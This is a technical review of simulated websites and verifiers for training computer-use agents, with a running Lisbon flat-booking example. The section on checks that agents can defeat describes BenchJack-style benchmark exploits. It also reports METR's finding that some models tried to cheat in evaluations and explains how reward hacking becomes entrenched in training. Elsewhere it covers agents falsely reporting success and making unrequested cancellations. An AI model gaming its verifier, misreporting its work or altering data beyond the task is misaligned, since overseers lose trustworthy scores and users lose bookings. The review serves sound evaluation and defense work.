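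Screenshots show how a site looks, but they leave out many of its rules. A screenshot of a booking page for flats in Lisbon doesn't show whether cancelling a booking frees the dates immediately, or whether two people can reserve the same flat at the same moment. A coding agent that builds a clone of the site from screenshots has to guess these rules from what it knows about similar software, and the clone may look right even if a guess is wrong.

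Four graduate students checked a small sample of the sites, with two students per site. They rated the sites' appearance 4.7 out of 5. Navigation and forms worked every time, but search worked only 81 per cent of the time. They judged that agents could carry out 90 per cent of the tasks as described, and that the automatic check was correct on 76 per cent.

Most of the wrong verdicts came from the database reset. The reset script refilled the database with random data but did not preserve the random seed, a number that makes a random generator repeat the same output, so prices could change after the system had worked out the correct answer. If a different flat became the cheapest after the reset, an agent that correctly found it would be marked wrong. Chae and colleagues found that rerunning the answer-finding program reliably detects and fixes this fault.

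Cloning also failed outright for 39 of 136 sites. The most common problems were missing start-up scripts and failed task generation. Other sites ran but clashed with each other because the researchers put more than 100 sites on a single server. Sites built around video or documents are also difficult to clone, and Chae and colleagues suggest replacing the videos and documents with dummy files.

The paper's summary gives a count of 149 sites, but its analysis of failures covers 136. Of those 136, 39 failed, leaving the 97 that the researchers used for training. If a failed site costs as much to generate as a successful one, each usable site costs about $5 rather than $3.60. That is still very little, which suggests that the expense is in checking which clones are usable.

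### Generating a site from a description

A coding agent can build a site from a description, so developers can ask for a yoga studio's booking page or a bank's transfer form without finding an existing one to copy. Google's Mirror Dimension builds its sites this way.

Kar and colleagues found that their generated sites had similar designs and content until they specified each site in more detail. They now pick the kind of business at random from 1,160 options and the visual style from 961, and specify a skill the site should exercise, such as choosing a date or using a map. This produced 2,810 sites, each with at least ten tasks.

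Faults are a more serious problem. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues examined 500 generated sites before any repair and found an average of 12.4 defects per site, which they sort into four types:

- **Structural:** a link is broken, or no link leads to a page.
- **Semantic:** a field contains an invalid value or placeholder text.
- **Consistency:** two pages disagree, for example about the price of the same flat.
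- **Feasibility:** a missing control or step makes a task impossible.

Semantic and structural defects were the most common, but feasibility defects were the most likely to block a task. Repair raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6 to 94.8 per cent. An agent that trained on the unrepaired sites and tried every task equally often would have spent about half its attempts on impossible tasks.

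Many of these faults arise because a language model writes each page separately. The listing page may send a flat's number and price to the booking page, while the booking page expects a number and dates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues try to prevent such mismatches in InfiniteWeb by settling the shared parts first. Their system receives a short description, such as "online bookstore website", and a picture of a real page to imitate in style. It then works backwards from what users will want to do:

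1. A language model writes realistic tasks for the site.
2. From the tasks, it works out what the site must store, which pages it needs and which commands those pages share. A purchase task, for example, requires products, a cart and orders.
3. It creates data that make the tasks possible. If a task asks for products under $50, the catalogue must contain some.
4. It writes tests and code in parallel. If the catalogue has products at $29.99 and $45, a test checks that a search for items under $50 returns exactly those two.
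5. It runs the tests, repairs the code after each failure and repeats this until all tests pass or it reaches a limit.
6. Meanwhile, another part of the system writes the pages, following the colours, fonts and spacing of the sample picture.

WebGen-Bench has an agent try out the functions of 101 generated sites. InfiniteWeb scored 85.6 per cent on it, compared with 81.2 per cent for OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 74.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Code, all using the same underlying model. Without the test-and-repair loop, InfiniteWeb's score fell to 80.6 per cent, slightly below Codex. A site cost about $1.93 in model calls and took around 20 minutes to generate.

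InfiniteWeb tests only the functions that its tasks require. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that this is enough, because the agent never learns from the parts of a site it doesn't use. The argument is strongest for an agent that already goes straight to its goal. But an agent in reinforcement learning makes many mistakes, and some will take it to untested pages. If it opens the wish list by accident and the back link is broken, it fails for a reason that would be rare on a real site. It also gets no practice recovering from that mistake.

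*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes CUA-Gym-Hub, a collection of 94 mock web applications chosen using a United States government database of occupations and Anthropic's data on how people use AI. For each application, one agent researches the real product, studies screenshots and writes a plan that includes the layout of every page. A second agent writes the application. A third operates every interactive element in a browser, compares the results with the plan and sends back any differences to be fixed.

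This test catches dead buttons that no task uses, but it cannot catch an error in the plan, because it checks the site against that plan. If the first agent writes a plan in which archiving a message deletes it, the second may build that behavior and the third will approve it.

The mocks also omit parts of real applications, either deliberately or because their developers lacked the means to reproduce them. The omissions Wang and colleagues list are login procedures, connections to outside services, network delays, request limits and rare server failures. An agent trained only on these mocks would have no experience of a payment service that stops responding during a purchase.

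### Echoverse's factory, step by step

Microsoft Research's Echoverse puts more effort into each site and builds far fewer of them. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, in *Echoverse*, describe ten full applications, among them a mail program, a bank, a health-records system and a lodging site called EchoStay. AI agents do most of the construction under human supervision, and the agents that build something are never its only judges. The process has eight steps:

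1. **Seeds.** People write a few scenarios that the site should support, with example tasks, features and skills that agents lack.
2. **Specification.** Agents expand the seeds into a full description of the application.
3. **Claims.** They turn the description into statements that an agent can test, about the site's pages, stored data and behaviour. For the Lisbon example, one claim might be that choosing two guests and pressing "Confirm" creates a booking for two.
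4. **Application.** Builder agents write the database, the server and the pages.
5. **Repair.** Verifier agents test each claim by operating the pages and reading the database. Fixer agents repair whatever is at fault. The site moves on when at least 95 per cent of the claims pass and none of the remaining failures is serious enough to block it.
6. **Tasks.** Agents write tasks about records that exist in the running database, and query the database for the correct outcome.
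7. **Feasibility.** Other agents check that each task refers to real records, is plausible, has the right difficulty label and can be completed through the pages.
8. **Second repair.** Triage agents group the failures that share a cause. Fixers repair them and undo any change that breaks something else. The process ends when at least 95 per cent of the surviving tasks pass.

The order matters most at the third step. The claims come from the workflows that agents are supposed to learn on the site, so a claim that passes is evidence that an agent can carry out part of a real task there. A test that only opened every page would miss a booking form that ignores the number of guests.

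Pandya and colleagues use the same idea to define what they call depth. A lodging site can be deep without gift cards if no task involves them, but it is shallow if nobody can set the number of guests, however many pages it has. Depth also requires actions to have effects elsewhere, so that a sent message reaches its recipient and a cancelled meeting disappears from both calendars. EchoStay has about 87 routes (addresses the server responds to), and successful attempts there take nearly 34 actions on average, compared with 14 for the Lisbon booking in the simple example.

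The agent that checks feasibility in the seventh step can read the site's source code and query its database as well as operate the pages, so it can tell an impossible task from a difficult one. Pandya and colleagues did not want to keep only tasks that some strong model had solved, because the collection would then reflect that model's strengths. By contrast, Weblica keeps a recording only if an agent succeeds with it, and CUA-Gym uses a strong model's attempts as one of its filters.

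The two 95 per cent thresholds still leave room for error. A collection of 1,000 tasks could pass with up to 50 that fail verification, and the second threshold applies only to the tasks left after the process discards others. An agent may train on each faulty task many times.

Echoverse also includes two collections of much narrower sites. Some agents can search, filter and open the right listing but then get stuck on an unfamiliar calendar, and another complete lodging site would give them only one more calendar to practise on. So the factory built 100 small sites around six kinds of date control, in ten different settings, and 200 around twenty kinds of search filter. It also built sites with different controls that are used only for testing.

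### Why the starting data matter

The tasks developers can set on a simulated website depend on its seed data, the records they load at the start. A booking system with only three flats is of little use for training, even if it works perfectly.

Suppose a site has twelve flats in Lisbon and each condition in a request rules out half of the remaining flats. After three conditions, such as two bedrooms, a washing machine and free dates in March, only one or two are left, so the agent has almost nothing to compare. With 400 flats, 50 would be left, and the agent would have to sort them or look through several pages of results to find the cheapest.

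Sparse data also make success by luck more likely. An agent that picks a flat at random will find the right one half the time if the site lists two, but only 2 per cent of the time if it lists 50. Training on the smaller site could therefore often reward careless choices.

Some tasks also require the site to have records of past activity. A request to rebook the flat from last summer requires an old booking, and a request to find a host's reply to a complaint requires the complaint. The records must also be consistent with each other, because an agent can't rebook a flat that is missing from the listings.

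Pandya and colleagues use public datasets where suitable ones exist. EchoStay draws on Inside Airbnb, a collection of publicly visible rental listings, and has 3,700 listings, 5,400 bookings and 5,300 reviews. EchoForum contains 2.55 million real comments. No such data are publicly available for private mail or health records, so a program generates the data under rules meant to keep them dense and consistent. The generated databases are much smaller. EchoCalendar has about 2,200 rows, including 196 events, compared with four million in EchoForum.

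InfiniteWeb writes the tasks first and then creates data to suit them. This guarantees that the required products exist, but the system must also create plausible wrong answers. For example, if only one book costs less than $50, the agent can find it without using the price filter.

Wang and colleagues change the data for each task and leave the application as it is. Their mail program can start with an empty inbox, a few urgent messages about a deadline or a large backlog, so the same code supports very different tasks. The task "Find the three messages that need an answer today" is trivial when the inbox holds a few urgent messages and hard when it holds a large backlog.

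### Tracing a failure to its cause

A failed attempt scores zero whether the agent made a mistake, the site has a broken control, the task is impossible, or the verifier checks for the wrong result. Pandya and colleagues therefore treat every failed attempt as a test of the site, the task and the verifier as well as of the agent.

If the Lisbon site always records one guest, whatever the agent selects, every attempt to book for two will fail. Reinforcement learning then has no successes to compare with the failures, so it wastes computing time. The damage can be worse if the guest control works occasionally, because training will favour whatever the agent happened to do when it worked, such as clicking twice.

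A fault in the site affects imitation learning differently. Echoverse trains its first agent on successful attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and discards the failures. If no booking for two can succeed, the training data will contain no example of an agent setting the number of guests correctly. The developers might later blame the model for lacking this skill, when the site caused the problem.

Echoverse sends failed attempts back to the agents that checked the tasks so they can find the cause. They check whether an agent could have reached the goal through the pages, whether the records named in the task exist, and whether the verifier tested the right thing. If the answer is unclear, they prefer to repair the environment, because Pandya and colleagues consider leaving out a good task less harmful than training on a bad one. Repairs may not loosen a task's requirements, since that would raise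 the pass rate without improving the site.

If the factory repairs every control that agents find difficult, it may remove some of the practice they need, because real sites have awkward controls too and their owners won't redesign them for agents. Pandya and colleagues point out that people often miss faults of this kind because they can operate the control without thinking about it, while an agent leaves the default value unchanged. It is debatable whether the site or the agent is at fault in such a case.

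### What the repairs achieved

Pandya and colleagues report the results of several repairs:

| Site | Fault | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoStay | Guest-count control prevented correct bookings | 48% of bookings could be completed | 78% |
| EchoForum | Faulty pages that also loaded slowly | 0 of 37 tasks solved | 36 of 37 |
| EchoChat | Verifier no longer matched the data | 34% of tasks could be graded | 99% |

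The EchoStay percentages would fit a set of 50 bookings, of which 24 (48 per cent) worked before the repair and 39 afterwards. Pandya and colleagues also report a gain of 15 bookings, but they describe it as 15 of the 24 that had been blocked. In a set of 50, 26 would have been blocked. The discrepancy is small and does not change the result.

Tasks often depend on the same control, so one repair can fix many of them. Triage agents therefore group failures before repairs begin. In EchoForge, for example, the server could perform an action that some tasks required, but the pages had no button for it.

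After two rounds of work on EchoStay, the success rate of a model trained on the site's tasks rose from 16.2 to 38.5 per cent. GPT-5.4, which provided the training examples, reaches 50.4 per cent.

This increase can't be attributed to the guest-count repair, because the revised site also had different tasks and new reference outcomes taken from the repaired database, and the researchers tested each model on the version it had trained on. The second model may have learned more, but its test may also have been easier. Pandya and colleagues say they could not have changed only the site, because a site where agents can't set the number of guests can't offer tasks that require it.

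The base model's score also suggests how much the test matters. The model had received only enough training to use the browser's actions, and it scored 20.5 per cent on EchoStay in the main comparison. That comparison appears to use the revised site, since it gives the same 50.4 per cent for GPT-5.4. If so, the base model did better on the revised site than the first trained model did on the original. The gain over the base model would then be 18 points, smaller than the 22.3-point difference between the two versions.

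For a fairer comparison, the researchers could have tested both trained models on the revised site with the same tasks. This would have separated the effect of better training from the effect of an easier test. It would still not isolate the effect of the guest-count control, because other parts of the site and its tasks changed in the same two rounds.

### The trade in clones and the objections of site owners

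Universities and large companies built most of the systems above for research, while start-ups build clones to sell. Chae and colleagues spend $3.60 on a site, so generating pages cannot account for the billion-dollar budget that Anthropic reportedly discussed. Their figure excludes the salaries of the people who run the system and the work of finding and repairing faults. A reliable collection of tasks is probably worth far more to a laboratory than the site's code.

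Some owners of the original sites object to being copied. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that lawyers for United Airlines had sent a takedown notice over a replica of the airline's website, alleging copyright infringement. A start-up run by Div Garg, the lead author of REAL, had made the replica. Garg removed United's logo and renamed the site "Fly Unified". The notice was only a demand and did not settle whether the replica was lawful.

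Copyright generally protects text, photographs, code and original graphic design, but not the idea of booking a flight or the steps it requires. A coding agent that works from screenshots doesn't copy the original site's code, but it may reproduce the site's wording, pictures or distinctive design. Copyright is a more direct concern for Weblica's recordings, since they contain the real pages. InfiniteWeb takes colours, fonts and spacing from a sample page and generates the rest, so it copies much less of any one site.

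Trademark law mainly covers names and logos that could mislead customers. A replica on a closed network is unlikely to mislead anyone, because no customer can visit it. A public replica with an airline's name and logo is riskier, since a traveller could mistake it for the real site and enter personal details.

A site's terms of service may matter even if the clone itself infringes nothing. Builders may have to visit the original site to take screenshots or record traffic, and the terms often restrict automated visits or copying. Whether the terms bind a visitor depends on the country and on how the visitor accepted them.

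In reply to these objections, Pandya and colleagues say that each Echoverse application represents a class of software rather than a particular product, and they name it accordingly. This helps with trademarks, but EchoStay still contains listings and reviews that real people wrote. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that cloning can raise concerns about intellectual property and terms of service, and they advise developers to clone only sites whose owners have given permission or to use their own templates. They took their own targets from Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks on real websites.

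They also argue that training on live sites would harm site owners more than cloning does. An agent that practises on a clone doesn't send spam, change real records or take up a real site's capacity. That is a good reason to prefer clones, but it doesn't give builders a right to use the owner's text or logo.

Removing names and logos also has a drawback for training. A model trained on many texts about United Airlines has probably seen none about an airline called Fly Unified, and may identify the site as a test.

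## Checking the final state with code

Developers control the database behind a simulated website, so they can judge an attempt by reading what it changed. An end-state check is a verifier that compares the database or files before and after the attempt and tests whether the differences include the change the task required. Outside developers can rarely do this on the live web, because a real lodging company, for example, won't let them read its bookings table.

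Echoverse (Pandya et al.) defines the state as the application's database, not the pages it displays. Each attempt runs on its own copy of the starting database, $D_0$. When the agent stops, the system lists every row that differs between $D_0$ and the final database, $D_T$, and the verifier checks that list for the required change.

The comparison with $D_0$ matters even when the reset works, because the starting data may already satisfy the request. Suppose the task is to mark a host's message as read, and the message was already read when the attempt began. A check of $D_T$ alone would pass an agent that did nothing, but Echoverse would fail it because the list of differences would be empty.

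### The Lisbon booking, row by row

Suppose the agent is using account 88, which already has a booking for a flat in Porto. Before the attempt, the site's bookings table contains this row for the account:

| Booking | Account | Flat | Arrival | Departure | Guests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5301 | 88 | 912 (Porto) | 3 April | 6 April | 2 | Confirmed |

The task's builder works out the reference before any agent starts. A query selects the two-bedroom flats in Lisbon that sleep at least two people and are free on the nights of 10 and 11 March, and sorts them by price. Flat 417 is the cheapest at €92 a night, followed by flat 388 at €96. The reference change is therefore one new confirmed booking of flat 417 for account 88, from 10 to 12 March, for two guests. The reference leaves out the booking's number and creation time because the site assigns those.

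After a correct attempt, the table has a second row for the account:

| Booking | Account | Flat | Arrival | Departure | Guests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5301 | 88 | 912 (Porto) | 3 April | 6 April | 2 | Confirmed |
| 5302 | 88 | 417 (Lisbon) | 10 March | 12 March | 2 | Confirmed |

Two rows in the calendar table have also changed because the nights of 10 and 11 March are now taken. The differences include a booking that matches the reference in every field, so the verifier returns success.

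Suppose the agent presses "Reserve", mistakes the summary page for a confirmation, and reports that the flat is booked. The bookings table still has only the Porto row, so the attempt fails even though the agent reported success. According to Pandya and colleagues, verifiers wrongly pass attempts mainly because they accept false claims like this one or answers that the agent found on the public web instead of in the application.

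In another attempt, the agent does everything correctly except set the number of guests. Booking 5302 has the right flat and dates but one guest instead of two, so the attempt fails. It would also fail if the site's guest control were broken, as EchoStay's was.

### Tasks that read, write or do both

Some tasks don't change the environment's state, so the verifier has to check the agent's reply. For example, if the request is "What does the cheapest two-bedroom flat cost per night?", the verifier still takes the correct answer, €92, from the database and compares the reply with it.

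Other tasks require both a change and a reply, such as "Book the cheapest flat and tell me the total price." The booking must be in the database and the reply must be €184. Echoverse scores the two parts separately and takes the lower result:

$$r = \min(r_{\text{read}}, r_{\text{write}})$$

In Echoverse, a task that combines reading and writing scores 0 if either part scores 0. An agent that books the right flat but reports the nightly price as the total gets 1 for writing and 0 for reading, so it scores 0 overall, whereas averaging the parts would give it 0.5. This rule affects 180 of the 353 distinct tasks in Echoverse's reinforcement learning run. Of the rest, 108 involve only writing and 65 only reading.

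Echoverse uses a language model for the final comparison because exact text matching would reject too many correct replies, such as "$288" when the database holds $287.62. The model receives the task, the reference and either the agent's reply or the list of database changes. It does not receive the trajectory or any screenshots, so its job is much narrower than judging whether a whole attempt looks successful.

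Pandya and colleagues publish the model's instructions, some of which are loose. For example, the model has to accept rounded prices, because pages may round them. If two Lisbon flats cost €91.60 and €92.10, the verifier would accept a reply of "€92" whichever flat the agent found.

The instructions for writing tasks also don't cover partly correct changes. They define a score of 1 as all required changes being present, and a score of 0 as none being present or the changes being completely wrong. The booking for one guest fits neither definition, because the new row is mostly right. The model will probably give it 0, but the instructions don't guarantee that. Code that compared the required fields one by one would give the same score every time, but someone would have to decide which fields each task requires.

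### Producing checks in bulk

Writing tasks and checks by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues gave the work to coding agents when they built CUA-Gym.

The obvious approach is to have one agent prepare a solved example and write the check. Wang and colleagues found that such a check tends to test how the agent built the example instead of whether the task is complete. For instance, the agent might save its solved spreadsheet under a particular name and then check for that name, although the task never mentioned one. CUA-Gym therefore divides the work:

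1. An orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, starts two virtual machines.
2. A generator agent writes two scripts. One sets up the starting state on the first machine, and the other produces the solved state on the second.
3. A discriminator agent writes the reward program from the task description. It can query the state of both machines through a restricted interface, but it cannot open the generator's scripts or working folder.
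4. The orchestrator runs the reward program on both machines.
5. If the result is unsatisfactory, the generator receives a report and the agents try again. After five unsuccessful rounds, the system drops the task.

The system accepts a task only if both of the generator's scripts run without errors, the reward program returns exactly 0 for the starting state and exactly 1 for the solved state, and a scan finds no forbidden patterns in the program. Forbidden patterns include returning success without inspecting anything and giving points because a file exists, whatever it contains.

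For the Lisbon task, the reward program would have to return 0 for the original database and 1 for the database with booking 5302. A program that checks only for a new Lisbon booking on account 88 would pass both tests, but it would also accept a booking for one guest or for the second-cheapest flat. Builders could catch this by running the program on several databases with slightly wrong bookings and requiring it to return 0 for each. CUA-Gym's acceptance conditions do not include such a test, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that overly loose checks may remain.

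Two later filters catch some of them. In the first, language models from different developers review each task and its check, and a strict majority must approve the task. This removed about 3,100 tasks, mostly because the request was ambiguous or the setup or reward was defective.

In the second filter, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each remaining task several times. The reward program and a model judge that looks at the final screenshot both score every attempt. If the two sets of scores differ too much, the task goes back for repair. If Sonnet never succeeds by either measure, the system removes the task as probably unsolvable. This filter removed another 1,278 tasks and left 32,112. Together, the two filters rejected about 12 per cent of the tasks that the earlier process had accepted.

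Real attempts include near misses, so the second filter can catch loose checks that the two-state test misses. But it works only if Sonnet makes the relevant mistake. If Sonnet always sets the number of guests correctly, a check that ignores that number will agree with the model judge every time. A weaker agent could then make that mistake in training and receive the full reward. The filter also removes tasks that are possible but too hard for Sonnet.

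Wang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that their checks are sound. An agent's test score often collapses when it learns to exploit its reward, but this did not happen in any of their training runs, which used 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 of the tasks. Widespread, easily exploited faults are therefore less likely, but individual tasks could still have bad checks.

### Testing a check by running it

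VeriEnv, by Chae and colleagues, uses one program to confirm that a task is possible and to find its answer. In one example, the agent has to sort apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and give the name and monthly rent of the first listing. A language model writes a short validation program that runs the same search through the cloned site's Python library. If the program returns an apartment, the task is possible, and the result becomes the reference answer. The check might then require the agent's reply to include "Reed-Hill Apartments".

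However, the validation program does not use the site's pages, so it can find the apartment even if the search box is broken. The task would then pass validation although an agent could not complete it in the intended way. Search was the weakest function when people tested VeriEnv's clones.

In GUI-Genesis, Cao and colleagues have a language model write a reward function inside each reconstructed app, where the function can read the app's internal data directly. The model reviews its own code and then writes a second program that clicks through the ideal solution in a browser. An app passes only if its controls respond and the reward function detects the result.

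This would catch the broken search box. But the same model writes the app, the reward function and the test, so if it misunderstands the request, all three may contain the same mistake. CUA-Gym's division of labour addresses that problem, though two agents can still misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

About 83 per cent of the GUI-Genesis apps passed their own tests within five attempts. Cao and colleagues kept the last version of the others, roughly 194 of 1,118, so that the tasks would match those in the comparison with live apps. Some of the rewards in the experiment may therefore have come from apps that had failed their tests.

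A check written in code gives the same result whenever it runs on the same state, but that result can be wrong. It was wrong for about a quarter of the VeriEnv checks that students reviewed. Chae and colleagues argue that the checks are still informative because anyone can inspect and rerun them. But until someone fixes a faulty check, it may give the same wrong reward on every attempt, so more attempts will not average the error out.

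There is little evidence so far that code checks produce better agents than model judges do. Cao and colleagues trained two agents in their reconstructions, one with code rewards and one with a model judge's rewards, then tested both on 149 tasks in real apps. The agent trained with code rewards completed 63 tasks (42.28 per cent), and the other completed 62 (41.61 per cent).

### All-or-nothing scores and partial credit

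An all-or-nothing check gives 1 if the attempt meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. A partial-credit check gives a fraction of the score for each requirement met. If the flat, the dates and the number of guests each count for a third, the Lisbon booking for one guest scores 0 on the all-or-nothing check and 0.67 with partial credit.

The difference between partial-credit and all-or-nothing scores grows with the length of the task. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and an agent meets each one 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Its average score with partial credit is 90 per cent, but it completes the whole task only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, of the time.

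OSWorld 2.0 has long tasks of this kind, and its results appear under both rules. A figure under one rule cannot be compared with a figure under the other. For example, take two agents that each attempt 100 tasks with five equal requirements:

| Agent | What it does | All-or-nothing | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completes 50 tasks and meets no requirement of the other 50 | 50% | 50% |
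| B | Meets four of the five requirements in every task | 0% | 80% |

Agent A scores higher under one rule and agent B under the other. B has not finished a single task, but comparing its 80 per cent with A's 50 per cent would suggest that B is far more useful. One figure cannot be converted into the other, because an average does not show how the points were spread across tasks. The partial-credit figure is never lower than the all-or-nothing figure for the same attempts.

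All-or-nothing scores are usually closer to what a user wants. A flat booked for the wrong week is useless to the traveller, and may be worse than no booking if it can't be refunded. Partial credit is more useful in training because it can distinguish between failures. Even if no attempt succeeds, an attempt that finds the right flat can score higher than one that never leaves the home page.

CUA-Gym's reward programs return fractional scores for reinforcement learning, but Wang and colleagues keep only Sonnet's full-score attempts as examples for imitation learning.

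Partial credit can also reward an agent for doing nothing. Cao and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for a beef burger without onions:

$$r = \alpha \cdot [\text{burger in cart}] + (1-\alpha) \cdot [\text{no onions in cart}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a burger with onions scores 0.5, as intended. But an empty cart also scores 0.5, because it contains no onions. An agent that does nothing therefore gets the same score as one that finds the restaurant and orders the burger with the wrong options.

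CUA-Gym would reject this function, because the starting state has to score exactly 0. One repair is to count the onions only if there is a burger:

$$r = [\text{burger in cart}] \cdot \big(\alpha + (1-\alpha) \cdot [\text{no onions in cart}]\big)$$

The empty cart now scores 0, the burger with onions 0.5 and the correct order 1. The original formula is only an illustration, so the reward functions in the actual apps may not have the same flaw.

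### Correct work that fails

A check can also be too strict. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that some of OSWorld's checks depended on websites that had since changed. One check looked for a page element by a name the site no longer used, so it marked correct actions as wrong. Such faults lowered agents' measured performance by 28 percentage points. That figure probably describes only the tasks that use websites, since many OSWorld tasks run entirely in desktop programs.

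Simulated websites change only when their developers change them, but a check can still stop matching the data, as EchoChat's did.

Checks also reject correct work when a task has more than one right answer. If flats 417 and 388 both cost €92, either satisfies a request for the cheapest flat, but a reference that names flat 417 fails an agent that books flat 388. The builder can change one of the prices or write the reference as a condition that any flat at the lowest price meets. For a request such as "book any flat under €100", the reference has to be a condition.

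In training, a wrong rejection discourages correct behaviour, just as a crash recorded as a failure does. If flats 388 and 417 both meet the request but the check accepts only flat 417, training will push an agent that books each flat in half its attempts towards flat 417.

### Checks that an agent can defeat

Even an accurate check fails if the agent can interfere with it or find the answers. In April 2026, researchers in Berkeley tested how easily this could happen. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that their automated agent solved no tasks but scored about 100 per cent on six of eight benchmarks (including WebArena), about 98 per cent on GAIA (a test for general AI assistants) and 73 per cent on OSWorld.

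The next month, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, described BenchJack, a tool for finding such weaknesses automatically. BenchJack directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code and find every point where the verifier relies on something the tested agent could influence. The coding agent then writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program must run the benchmark in the normal way and may use only the information and actions available to a model during a test.

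BenchJack obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld. It scored above 90 per cent on OSWorld, compared with 73 per cent in April, probably because the newer exploit was better. The tool reported 219 flaws in total. OSWorld's main weakness was that its verifier relied on output that the agent could affect. In WebArena, the agent could access the reference answers, and some checks matched text too loosely.

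These results do not show that published scores on the two benchmarks are false, because BenchJack studies the verifier's code in advance and tries to cheat, whereas an ordinary agent gets only a task. But models sometimes look for ways to cheat without being told to. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in over 30 per cent of evaluation runs.

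The risk is greater in training than in testing. An agent that finds a shortcut in a benchmark gets one undeserved score, but in reinforcement learning it also gets a reward that makes it more likely to use the shortcut again. Over thousands of attempts, the shortcut could become the agent's main strategy.

Wang, Li and colleagues also tested whether the benchmarks could be repaired. They had a second coding agent patch each benchmark, then ran BenchJack on the patched version. The first patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. A single round of patching cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks.

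They then repeated the process on the four benchmarks with the soundest designs. Within three rounds, BenchJack could no longer exploit any task in WebArena or OSWorld, and fewer than 10 per cent of tasks were vulnerable in the other two. Exploits that BenchJack did not find may remain. The attacker and the defender both ran on Claude Code, so they may have missed the same things.

The share of vulnerable tasks is also an incomplete measure of a repair, because a verifier that rejected every attempt would leave no task vulnerable but would be useless. Each patched check therefore has to accept a set of known correct solutions as well as resist attack.

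Patches helped least where the agent and the verifier shared a machine or a process, because the agent could affect everything the verifier relied on. The remedy is to keep the verifier and the reference answers where the agent cannot reach them. In Echoverse, the grader runs outside the environment and reads the database after the agent stops. VeriEnv never gives the agent access to the library its checks use.

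An agent that can only click and type in a browser has far fewer ways to interfere than one with a command line. It can still put text into the database, for example by messaging a host. If a language model compares the database changes with the reference, it will also read that text, which could influence its verdict, so developers have to guard against this.

### Changes that nobody asked for

Suppose that the agent books flat 417 correctly and then opens the list of bookings to make sure. It clicks in the wrong row and cancels the Porto trip. The account's rows now look like this:

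| Booking | Account | Flat | Arrival | Departure | Guests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5301 | 88 | 912 (Porto) | 3 April | 6 April | 2 | Cancelled |
| 5302 | 88 | 417 (Lisbon) | 10 March | 12 March | 2 | Confirmed |

If an agent makes the required booking but also cancels the user's April trip, a verifier that checks only for the booking returns a success. If training then rewards the whole attempt, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the cancellation along with the correct steps.

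This attempt would pass under Echoverse's rules, because Pandya and colleagues tell the comparing model to accept extra changes as long as the required one is present. In their example, which is harmless, an agent marks an email as read and also stars it. Here, the model's list of changes includes the cancellation, but the model is instructed to ignore it.

The two possible rules can be written precisely. Let $\Delta$ be the set of all changes in an attempt, $R$ the changes that the task requires and $A$ other changes that the builder considers acceptable. A tolerant check passes an attempt if

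$$R \subseteq \Delta$$

so every required change must be present. A strict check passes it if

$$R \subseteq \Delta \subseteq R \cup A$$

so every required change must be present, and every other change must be on the acceptable list.

The main argument for tolerance is that $A$ is hard to write. Ordinary use of a website changes a lot of data. The Lisbon booking changes the flat's calendar, and the site may also record searches, recently viewed flats and the time of the last login. If the builder leaves any of these out of $A$, every correct attempt fails. EchoStay has 23 tables, so the builder is likely to miss something. Some extra actions are also reasonable. A careful agent might save three flats to a wish list while comparing them, and a strict check could discourage that.

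One reason to use a strict check is that the user expects the agent to leave other bookings alone. A tolerant check is also easier to exploit, because an agent could book every two-bedroom flat in Lisbon and the list of changes would include the right booking. Unwanted bookings can also happen by accident. If the agent books flat 388 by mistake, then notices and books flat 417 without cancelling the first, it passes the tolerant check even though the user pays for both.

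AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, is an early example of strict checking. Agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps, such as email, shopping and payment apps. The tests check for the required changes and fail any attempt that also makes unexpected ones.

Developers could apply the strict rule only to bookings, payments and messages, where an unwanted change would matter most to a user, and ignore search histories and login times. They could also fill in most of $A$ automatically by running several correct attempts and recording which rows change each time. For the Lisbon task, protecting the bookings table alone would catch the cancelled Porto trip, the duplicate booking and the agent that books every flat.

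Even a strict check compares the state at only two moments. Wang and colleagues point out that CUA-Gym's rewards cannot distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state. An agent could delete a document, retype it and pass. Some applications keep a history that helps. Echoverse's health-records system, EchoCare, writes each change to an audit trail, so a change that the agent later reverses still leaves a row in the database. Reading someone's private messages may change no data, in which case a verifier can detect it only from a record of the agent's actions.

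## Judging success with a model

On a real lodging site, developers can't read the database to check whether an agent booked a flat in Lisbon. They can instead use a model judge, a language or vision model that takes the record of an attempt and labels it a success or a failure.

### Where code cannot decide

A judge can be useful when the database is hidden or the environment no longer exists. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSReward* that developers also need to grade old collections of trajectories, which have no live machine left to inspect.

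Some requests, such as "Find a quiet flat that would suit a couple with a baby", have no single right answer. The environment's builder could list every acceptable flat in advance, but would first have to decide how quiet a flat must be. A request to summarize a flat's reviews can be answered correctly in even more ways.

Individual steps are also hard to grade with code, because an end-state check grades only the attempt as a whole. A rule can compare each action with the matching action in a successful recording, but *PRO-CUA* (2026) describes two problems with this. The rule may mark down a valid alternative, such as sorting by price before filtering for two bedrooms when the recording did the reverse. It also can't score steps in failed attempts. Once the agent has chosen the wrong dates, no successful recording shows what it should do next. PRO-CUA instead uses a process reward model,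 which scores individual actions.

### The basic judge and its typical mistake

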